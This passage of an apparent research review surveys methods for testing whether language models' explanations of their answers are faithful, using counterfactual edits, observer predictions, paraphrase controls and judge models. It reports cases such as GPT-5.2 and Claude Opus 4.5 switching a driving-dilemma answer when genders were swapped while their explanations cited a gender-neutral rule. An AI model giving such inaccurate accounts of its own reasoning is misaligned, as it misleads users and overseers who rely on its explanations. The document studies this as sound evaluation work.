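| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, more capable models did not clearly do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, at 36.5%. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all. For the Qwen models, the short explanation addressed to the user helped observers more than the chain of thought did, though the chain of thought was over five times as long.

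Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes of answer. When the target model kept its answer, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a new one 17 to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20%. Learning that the model changes its answer less often than expected is useful, but it is less specific than knowing which change to the input would alter the answer.

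Randomness limits how high the score can go. Each target model answered each question only once, and if its answer varies between runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. To find the limit, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two of the models and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91.0% and the actual gain 34.9%. The actual gains were therefore about 46% and 38% of the attainable maximum, and randomness accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

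### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in their summary of the study that if a hiring model's explanation is that it ignored gender and race, an observer will expect the same decision for an applicant of another gender or race. GPT-5.2 failed a test of this kind on one of the driving dilemmas, in which a car with failed brakes will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that a car should not actively steer into people when the number of deaths is equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The men die in both cases, but the explanation never mentions gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

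Each model answered each version once, so a single switch could be chance, although two models are less likely to switch in the same direction by chance. The example is also not typical of the failures. On the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead all the observers when the related record had a different race, sex or age. In the breast-cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised the risk most, making a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how a model uses complicated factors, not an attempt to conceal bias.

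Across the reported models, all five observers were wrong in roughly 6 to 15% of cases. If each observer erred independently about one time in five, all five would be wrong in only 0.03% of cases, so they tend to fail on the same questions. The share of explanations that cause all five to go wrong must be lower than the reported figures, which include cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation and cases in which the target model happened to give an unusual answer.

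### People gained confidence but little accuracy

The observers in that experiment were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar two-step test that also included people. The test used the same collection of general-knowledge questions as Chen and colleagues, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Of the seven kinds of follow-up question, language models wrote three freely. The other four each made a specific kind of change, such as replacing a key word with a related one, turning "all" into "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption.

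Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average with GPT-3.5-turbo as the observer, and by about 15 with the stronger GPT-4.1. These gains look much larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but a good deal of the difference comes from the scoring. Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong answer when an observer model declined to guess.

In one of their conditions, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Without explanations, it guessed on 74.5% of the questions and was right on 83.5% of its guesses, for an overall accuracy of 62.2%. With explanations written after the answer, it guessed on 91.0% and was right on 88.6% of those, for an overall accuracy of 80.7%. If it had guessed on 91.0% but still been right on only 83.5% of its guesses, its overall accuracy would have been 76.0%. About 14 points of the 18.5-point gain therefore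 came from guessing more often.

The 28 human participants had to answer "yes" or "no" every time. After they read the explanations, their accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. On 700 predictions this is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance, and they were seeing the questions for the second time. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A user who reads such an explanation may therefore feel much more confident about understanding the model but understand it hardly any better. This fits the earlier finding that convincing explanations are no more precise than others.

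The participants' notes suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up question, but had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. For example, one original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no, partly because their shape and weight are wrong. The follow-up supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match a pin's size, shape and weight. On questions that reversed an assumption like this, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

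### Knowing the criteria without knowing the tipping point

These mostly positive results do not necessarily conflict with the tabular tests of 2025, in which only 20 to 36% of the edits that models offered as the smallest possible were valid. The same gap in a model's self-knowledge affects results on the two tests very differently.

The same odd model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone, answering "low" at 124 or below and "high" above that. Suppose its explanation is almost correct but gives the limit as 130. An observer who believes this will wrongly predict the model's answer only for patients between 125 and 130. If the patients' pressures are spread evenly from 90 to 180, that is about 7% of them, so the explanation is very helpful to the observer. But if the model is asked for the smallest edit that would turn "high" into "low", it will propose 130 for every patient above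 130, and every one of these edits will fail because the model still answers "high" at 130.

A model can therefore convey what its answers generally depend on without being able to locate the point where they change. The design of the 2026 experiment made this easier. Mayne and colleagues grouped numerical features into broad categories such as "normal blood pressure" or "between 40 and 50 years old", so no question required an exact limit. The target model also did not have to predict anything, because the observers worked out what followed from its reasons. Those reasons need not involve much self-knowledge, since an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer helped observers almost as much.

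The two experiments share no target models, so progress between 2025 and 2026 could account for some of the difference. But Gemma 3 4B's high score suggests that progress does not account for most of it.

### What the score depends on

The normalized gain of a third is an average, and the gain varied widely between datasets and models. Averaged over the target models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes records and only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted better without its explanations. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious. A doctor treating one patient needs to know whether a particular explanation is reliable, and an average score doesn't establish that.

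A model's stated confidence partly indicates how much its explanation will help observers make predictions. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised observers' accuracy by 17 points when its stated confidence was high, 9 points when it was medium and 3 when it was low. The pattern was similar for the other commercial models but not for the smaller open ones. Oddly, confidence did not indicate whether the answers themselves were correct.

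The choice of related questions matters at least as much as the choice of model. For Qwen3-32B, explanations became less useful as the related records differed in more features. When Mayne and colleagues moved from tables to short written scenarios about social stereotypes, with a language model making the edits, normalized gain fell from 35.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Hong and Roth found that adding background facts to a question left GPT-4.1 with almost nothing to gain from the explanations, because it could already predict most of GPT-4's answers. No neutral set of questions can settle how good an explanation is, so a tester has to choose questions that resemble the ones users will face.

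Stronger observers also gain less. In the 2026 experiment, the two stronger observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5 points, while the three weaker ones improved by 11 or 12. After normalization, the stronger two still closed less of the gap, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker three.

The restriction to two answers is the hardest limit to remove. With two options, an observer only has to predict which one the model will choose, and random guessing would be right half the time. There is also no way to score an honest statement of uncertainty. In one dilemma with equal deaths on both sides, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily, and only repeated runs could show whether that was true.

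Chen and colleagues explain why free text is harder. If a model's explanation is that its summaries include named people and places, an observer can write a summary that follows this rule but has hardly a sentence in common with the model's. They suggest asking the observer to pick out the model's real summary from among fakes that break the rule. Limpijankit and colleagues have since adapted the test to news summaries and medical suggestions.

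## Choosing an edit and deciding whether a long answer has changed

To test an explanation of a long answer, a tester has to choose an edit to the question and then decide whether the new answer differs in the relevant way. Both steps are easy when the input is a table of patient data and the answer is yes or no. They are harder with long text, because a two-page question can be edited in countless ways and two answers to the same question differ in wording even without an edit. The tester's choices at each step can therefore change the result.

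### Searching for a small edit

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, treat the choice of edit as a search problem. They look for the prompt x that minimises

d(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ δ,

where x₀ is the original prompt, y₀ and y are the model's responses to the two prompts, and d counts how many pieces of text the edit replaces. The function g scores how much the responses differ in some respect that the user chooses, and δ is the score the edit has to reach. One version of g estimates how strongly the new response contradicts the old one. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a question about right-wing conservatism got the reply that political trends are complex, and the same question about conservatism in general got a contradictory reply.

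Luss and colleagues' simpler algorithm cuts the prompt into n pieces, replaces each piece in turn with text from another model, and runs all n edited prompts. It keeps the best replacement and repeats the process on the remaining pieces until the score reaches δ. For a 200-word prompt cut into single words, this can take 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs. A full search would cover all 2²⁰⁰ combinations of words, with every possible replacement for each. The simpler algorithm can miss two words that matter only together, so the edit it finds may not be the smallest. Because runs on long documents take a lot of compute, they add a second algorithm that works within a fixed limit on the number of runs.

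Strict minimality is therefore unachievable, and a more realistic goal is an edit that changes only the one thing named in the explanation.

### Editing words or concepts

The easiest edit is to insert a word. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) insert words into a model's input and, when the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the new word. A program can do this thousands of times, but Mayne and colleagues (2026) object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. A patient also wants to know whether her symptoms affected the answer, and adding an adjective is unlikely to show that.

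*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) edits concepts instead, such as a person's age or gender. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it picked the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

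To do this at scale, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one of them changed. Matton and colleagues then calculate two numbers for each concept. One is its causal effect, meaning how far the distribution of answers moves:

CE = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) ).

Here c′ runs over the concept's alternative values, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The other number is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is high when the explanations mention the concepts with large effects and leave out those with small ones.

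The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version of a question and pooled the estimates for similar concepts to reduce noise. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These figures are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, GPT-4o's 90% interval on the first set runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

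Removing a concept and replacing it can lead to different findings. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that it was undetermined. When an edit removed the references to wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man asking for help, so those references had made them more cautious. When another edit swapped which man was rich, both became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, so it also mattered which man was rich. Their explanations mentioned neither influence.

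For medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what should follow from a small change in a clinical measurement. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had less than a third of the effect.

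Concepts in a real question are often connected, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes handles these connections badly. When Mayne and colleagues used the method, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They also argue that changing one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how several concepts work together. Their solution is to use real records, but this doesn't work for an essay prompt, which has no table of similar cases to draw on.

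Larger edits can also test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, no one can infer from this whether it will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that even a precise edit to one concept can mislead. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Most of the changes after the gender swap may therefore have been unrelated to gender.

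One recommendation is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%.

With this control, Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for one style edit on the smaller of two models. They also compared the edits with the random variation between runs of the unchanged prompt. The edit's effect exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing, so repeated sampling is not enough without a paraphrase control.

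The control can still detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. But paraphrases sometimes alter meaning, which makes the test stricter than intended, and the reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions. Its results therefore do not prove that gender has no influence.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes *sampling stability*, which is how little a model's choices vary between runs of one prompt, from *perturbation stability*, which is how little they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Anyone who attributes a changed answer to an edit has to rule out both kinds of variation.

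### Comparing sets of long answers

Two long answers to the same prompt will differ even without an edit, so a tester has to compare sets of answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample k answers to each prompt and convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the edited prompt's answers. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one they observed.

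This method can ignore superficial rewording, such as changing "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" to "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Measures based on shared words reacted strongly to such small changes and were less reliable. In one experiment, telling GPT-4 to answer a health question as a doctor had no detectable effect, but telling it to answer as a comedian did. Changes were harder to detect when the prompt was long, which is a drawback for the questions considered here.

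More seriously, the test does not identify what changed. In a 1,000-word medical answer, removing the one sentence that recommends seeing a specialist might barely affect the similarity, while a change of tone might affect it a lot. A tester checking an explanation of why the answer recommended a specialist needs a more specific test.

One option is to split every answer into claims and record which answers contain each claim. This could show that the advice to see a specialist disappeared while the advice to rest remained. But someone has to decide when two differently worded claims count as the same. A long answer can also contain dozens of claims, each of which may appear or disappear by chance.

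The narrowest option is to compare the behaviour rate of one yes/no property, such as whether the answer advises seeing a specialist. This ignores the rest of the answer, which is reasonable if the explanation concerned only that advice. It works less well when the explanation is of an essay's overall shape, which no single property captures.

### How many answers to sample

Here is an invented example. A model advises a patient to see a specialist and explains that it did so because the symptoms had lasted three months. A tester removes the duration and samples 30 answers to each version of the question. The advice appears in 24 of 30 answers to the original and 9 of 30 answers to the edited version, so its rate falls from 80% to 30%. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n answers, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

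p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 · √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ].

This gives a drop of 50 points with an interval of about 28 to 72. The edit almost certainly had an effect, which could be moderate or very large. With 10 answers to each version and the same rates, the interval would be about 12 to 88. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers.

Researchers would learn very little from a single answer to each version. If the true rate of the advice is 80% before the edit and 30% after it, the advice would disappear in 56% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7), be present in both answers or absent from both in 38%, and appear only after the edit in 6%. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness. The explanation can also vary between runs, so the same model might have attributed its advice to the patient's age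 in another run.

*Beyond One Output* (2026) reports interviews with professional prompt writers who had also learned not to trust single outputs. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

The invented tester should also reword the question without removing the three months. If the advice then appeared in only 10 of 30 answers, the wording would account for most of the original drop. The tester should run both versions at around the same time, because a commercial model can change without notice. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that the same model, with the same settings and prompt, appeared to give a different distribution of answers on different dates.

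### Checking many properties

Suppose the tester checks twenty properties of the answers instead of one, and counts each change as real if it is significant at the 5% level. If the edit affects none of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Properties of the same answer are often related, which changes this probability, but the tester should still expect one false positive on average. Rauba and colleagues recommend the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each change has to be significant at the 0.25% level. In the invented example, the interval for 30 answers per version would widen to about 16 to 84 points, so the drop would still be significant. With 10 answers per version, the interval would include zero.

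A tester who reads the answers first and then picks a property that seems to have changed has the same problem, because they have in effect checked many properties. To avoid this, the tester can write down the property before running the edit or confirm the change on new answers.

### An agent that chooses the edits

Karvonen and colleagues combined these ideas in CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for surprising behaviour and then investigates its causes. It has four steps:

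1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer. This question stays fixed from then on.
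3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, samples 30 new answers, and uses the result to choose its next edit. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the yes/no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

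In the `randomNum` case, the yes/no question was whether the answer treated the parameter `max` as the upper limit of the function's output. After the renaming, the number of answers that did so fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. By the formula above, this is a drop of 83 percentage points, with an interval of about 70 to 97. One edit could not show why the new names helped, so the investigator tried others. The error persisted with `upper` and `lower` but became rare with `multiplier` and `offset`, which supports the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model. A fixed list of edits would probably not have included that comparison.

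Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a given edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the claims in between. This gap reduces labelling errors caused by sampling. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the measured change will be 50 points or more about 0.01% of the time with 30 answers to each version, and about 4% of the time with 10.

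The gap also excludes many real effects. If an edit reduces a behaviour's rate from 40% to zero, the claim that it affects the behaviour still does not count as true. Good results on these claims are therefore evidence only about how well large effects can be predicted, not moderate ones.

Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. The first uses a judge model to discard vague causes. The second has another agent write its own version of each edit from a short description, and the claim is kept only if the effect recurs. The third discards edits that change several things at once. The second filter partly addresses the problem that Yang and colleagues raise, because an effect that depends on the exact wording of an edit is unlikely to recur when the edit is reworded.

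For Gemma-3-27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing the true and false ones. Only 1,076 claims remained for the more capable Qwen3.5-397B, because fewer of its behaviours had a concrete cause. The claims therefore come from the behaviours that are easiest to explain.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge models, or $3,300 for a full evaluation run, excluding the cost of running the target model. About half of the fee pays for the experiments, and most of the rest pays for the five verification scores. Cheaper investigator models can do the work for less than a tenth of the price, which matters when the results are used to train models that predict their own behaviour.

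Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, and they expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. CHIVE also stops each answer at 500 tokens, or very roughly 400 words, so it has shown that the method works for free text but not whether it works for very long documents.

### What errors by the judge do to the result

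A behaviour rate is only as accurate as the judge model that decides which answers have the property. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how the judge's mistakes distort it. Let q₁ be the share of answers with the property that the judge correctly accepts, and q₀ the share of answers without it that the judge correctly rejects. If the true rate is θ, the average measured rate is

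(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Lee and colleagues use q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as an illustration. With these values, true rates of 80% and 30% in the invented example would appear as 78% and 48%, so a real drop of 50 points would look like a drop of 30. If q₀ and q₁ are known, solving the formula for θ corrects the error. In practice, people have to label a sample of answers to estimate q₀ and q₁.

If the judge is equally accurate on both sets of answers, its errors shrink the measured drop but cannot create one. But if an edit makes the answers vaguer, the judge may miss more of the indirect advice to see a specialist, and the rate would seem to fall even if the model gave the advice just as often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two true rates are close, even a modest remaining bias can make one look higher when it is not.

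Sampling more answers does not help with this kind of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calculated intervals from the raw verdicts of several judges over 1,000 random splits of the data. For the most biased judges, the intervals never contained the true rate.

### How well judges assess long answers

Judge models do poorly at assessing the overall quality of long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human experts on research reports, surveys, stories and other texts that averaged about 9,200 tokens. Depending on the dataset, the judges scored texts one at a time, compared two or ranked several. On most datasets, accuracy was how often a judge and the experts preferred the same text in a pair. Average accuracy across 32 combinations of judge and instructions was 56%, and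 the best combination reached 67%.

The order of the texts had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o mini contradicted its earlier preference for 79% of pairs, GPT-5.2 for 46%, and Kimi K2.6 for 11%. Length by itself had a less consistent effect, as accuracy generally fell with length on only three of the six datasets.

A judge can also give a high score to a long answer that barely addresses the question. One 12,000-token answer about computational chemistry had only a few sentences on the user's problem, how to choose the direction of an electric field. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

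Judges do much better when they have something specific to check. Giving them a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82% when they had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct final answer. This suggests that judges are better used to answer narrow yes/no questions, as in CHIVE, than to compare two answers in general.

Studies of yes/no criteria mostly support this. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked software specifications against 852 criteria and agreed with each other on 89.6% of them. A single judge model agreed with a person on 89.9% on average. *PRBench* (2025), on professional reasoning, also found that two of its three judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Adding a middle grade lowers agreement. On the long research reports in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the agreement score between judges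 and people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades.

But results vary between judges and subjects. On 50 criteria for medical answers, one judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) was right 62.7% of the time, almost 25 points below the physicians' level of agreement. Two others reached 82% and 87%, which was not clearly below the physicians. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts and judges checked research plans against criteria. When the experts found a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time. However, the judges were systematically stricter than the experts about what counted as met, so judges like these would underestimate how often a property occurs.

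High agreement can also be misleading. If 90% of answers have a property, a judge that always replies "yes" will agree with people 90% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance for each of the 21 judge models. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) repeated their own scores 97% and 92% of the time, but this doesn't show that the scores were right, because a judge can repeat a mistake.

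Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority verdict of nine judgments agreed with the two reviewers about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three language models was less accurate than the best single judge on every dataset. In 83 cases where another kind of judge was confidently wrong, the median was the same wrong answer. To find errors that judges share, people have to label a sample of answers to both the original and the edited question.

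## What has been measured on long written answers

No study published by December 2026 appears to have asked a model to edit a question so that a particular claim in its own long answer would change, and then given the model the edited question. The closest is the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, in which models edit a prompt so that they would refuse it. Although a refusal can be long, there are still only two possible outcomes, refusing or complying.

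The evidence on long answers comes from related tests. Limpijankit and colleagues measured how well an explanation of one long answer predicts the contents of another. Other researchers removed or altered the passages that a model cites to see whether its claims depend on them.

### Counting the expected points in a new answer

Limpijankit and colleagues adapt Chen and colleagues' precision measure so that a reader only has to predict some of a summary's content, not its wording. They split an explanation into points, such as "the key event" and "relevant quotes". If a new article contains those points, the reader should expect the model's summary to contain them too.

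A new input x′ is *simulatable* if the explanation supports a prediction about it, which here means that x′ contains every point:

simulatability(x′) = 1 if every point a in e appears in x′, otherwise 0.

For simulatable inputs, precision is the share of the points that appear in the model's new output M(x′):

precision(x′) = |{a in e that appear in M(x′)}| / |{a in e}|.

Generality is again one minus the average similarity between pairs of simulatable inputs. Medical advice needs one change to this scheme, because a symptom in the question may not reappear in the advice. The points in a medical explanation therefore fall into patient details, which determine simulatability, and suggestions, which determine precision.

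In an invented example, a runner's knee is swollen and hurts after running. The model advises rest, ice and seeing a physiotherapist, and explains that swelling and pain after running suggest overuse, which calls for those three measures. The explanation contains two details about the patient and three suggestions.

- A tennis player asks about a swollen knee that also hurts after running. Both details are present, so simulatability is 1. The model advises rest, ice and painkillers, for a precision of 2/3.
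- Another runner has the pain but no swelling. Simulatability is 0, and the question drops out.

If two more questions are simulatable, there are three pairs to compare. If their similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and generality is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The unexpected painkillers do not lower the model's precision, because precision counts only expected points. An answer that recommended every common treatment would therefore score very well.

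### Results for news summaries and medical advice

In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered questions from a Taiwanese health website. It also explained each answer, split the explanation into points and wrote three new inputs for each one. Student annotators then checked which points appeared in the new inputs and outputs. Each combination of task and order had about 15 explanations.

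| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summary | After the answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

These figures are shares of points, not of answers that met every expectation. If an explanation should include four points, and each appears independently with probability 0.8, all four appear only 41% of the time.

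A larger automatic evaluation used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the annotators. Three target models each produced 50 explanations per task, with five new inputs per explanation. The precision of the explanations was as follows.

| Target model | News, explained before | News, explained after | Medical, explained before | Medical, explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
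| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

For news, explanations written before the summary did better with all three models, but in the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, explanations written after it did better. It is therefore unclear from these experiments which order is better.

Limpijankit and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On news, pairs of annotators averaged 0.54, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.61 with the annotators. On medical advice, pairs of annotators averaged 0.74, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.65 with them. GPT-4 Turbo was about as reliable as another student annotator on news and somewhat less reliable on medical advice. One pair of news annotators reached only 0.35, perhaps because points such as "surprising details" depend heavily on the reader's judgment.

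These results may not hold for current models, because all of the models tested are old. GPT-4 Turbo came out in late 2023, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025.

### Why the medical scores are hard to interpret

Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions were simulatable, compared with nearly all of the new articles. GPT-4 Turbo was told to include the symptoms from the explanation, but it left out at least one patient detail in each of the other 38. In the automatic evaluation, between 55 and 122 of the 250 medical questions per condition were usable, and these came from only 24 to 36 of the 50 explanations. The scores probably overrepresent explanations with few details, which are easier to match.

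The splitting was also unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the 13 errors in 30 medical explanations, eight were omissions only. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the model had suggested it as a cause. A new question would then have to mention asthma to count as simulatable. If the splitting instead omits a symptom, a question without that symptom can count as simulatable, and the model then loses points for sensibly giving different advice.

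Even with perfect splitting, the definition would be flawed, because it requires the original details to be present but allows any number of new ones. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of a person who has chest pain during exercise. A model might advise them to warm up properly and train less hard. If the person has also started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead advise them to stop taking it. The second question contains every detail of the first, so the test counts the new advice as a failure of the explanation.

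To check their method, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation while it answered the new questions, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores are low because the model fails to follow its explanations, not because of the evaluation setup.

The check shows that the expected points can appear in the new answers and that the scoring recognises them when they do, although a scorer that marked every point as present would also pass. But a model can copy a list of suggestions into an answer whether or not the list explains anything, so an invented explanation would presumably also score 1.00. The check also cannot reveal the problem of added symptoms, because a model given the old explanation may repeat the advice to warm up even when the supplement matters more.

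### Whether the kind of task explains the gap

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain their answers better on skill-based tasks, such as summarising, than on knowledge-based ones, such as giving medical advice. A model summarises by picking out key elements of the text in front of it, while medical advice requires it to combine the patient's details with facts from its training.

This may be right, but the experiment varied more than the kind of task. The news prompt required abstract explanations and included a warning of a heavy penalty for specific ones, while the medical prompts required the patient's situation and concrete next steps. An explanation such as "include the key event" applies to almost any article, and almost any summary satisfies it. The prompt for the new articles also specified that GPT-4 Turbo should be able to "confidently guess" each article's summary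 from the explanation.

The study has no control group of readers who predict without seeing the explanation. Even without it, readers would probably expect a news summary to include the key event. The model also wrote the original and new summaries with the same prompt and the same worked examples of explanations and summaries, so some of the consistency may come from those examples.

The order of explanation and answer is another reason for doubt. The average gap between news and medical advice across the three models was about 34 percentage points when the explanation came first, but about 10 points when it came after the answer. In the latter case, Llama 3.3 70B showed no gap. The explanation-first medical prompt asked for several next steps in the explanation, followed by concise advice. A model that followed both instructions might well leave some of the steps out of its advice, which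 would lower its precision.

A fairer comparison would ask for equally general explanations of both tasks. For medical advice, such an explanation might be that the answer names the most likely cause and then a specialist to see. These results support only the narrower conclusion that general descriptions of a summary carry over to new articles better than specific medical suggestions carry over to new patients.

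### Citations and the removal test

Many systems answer questions by retrieving documents, adding them to the prompt and having the model cite them. A citation is a very short explanation. It suggests the counterfactual that the model might not have made the claim without the cited passage.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited passage supports the claim and causally influenced it. A model can instead answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. Checking whether the passage supports the claim cannot reveal post-rationalisation, because the passage supports the claim in both cases.

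A removal test can measure the causal part. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for finding the sentences that led a model to make a statement:

1. Delete each sentence of the supplied documents with probability 1/2.
2. Calculate how probable the model's original statement is, given only the remaining sentences.
3. Repeat this with new random deletions, 32 times in all.
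4. Fit a linear model that predicts the statement's log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, and the remaining weights show which sentences mattered.

In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The method still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer.

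To test the result, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k sentences with the highest weights and measure

drop = log p(statement | all sentences) − log p(statement | all but those k).

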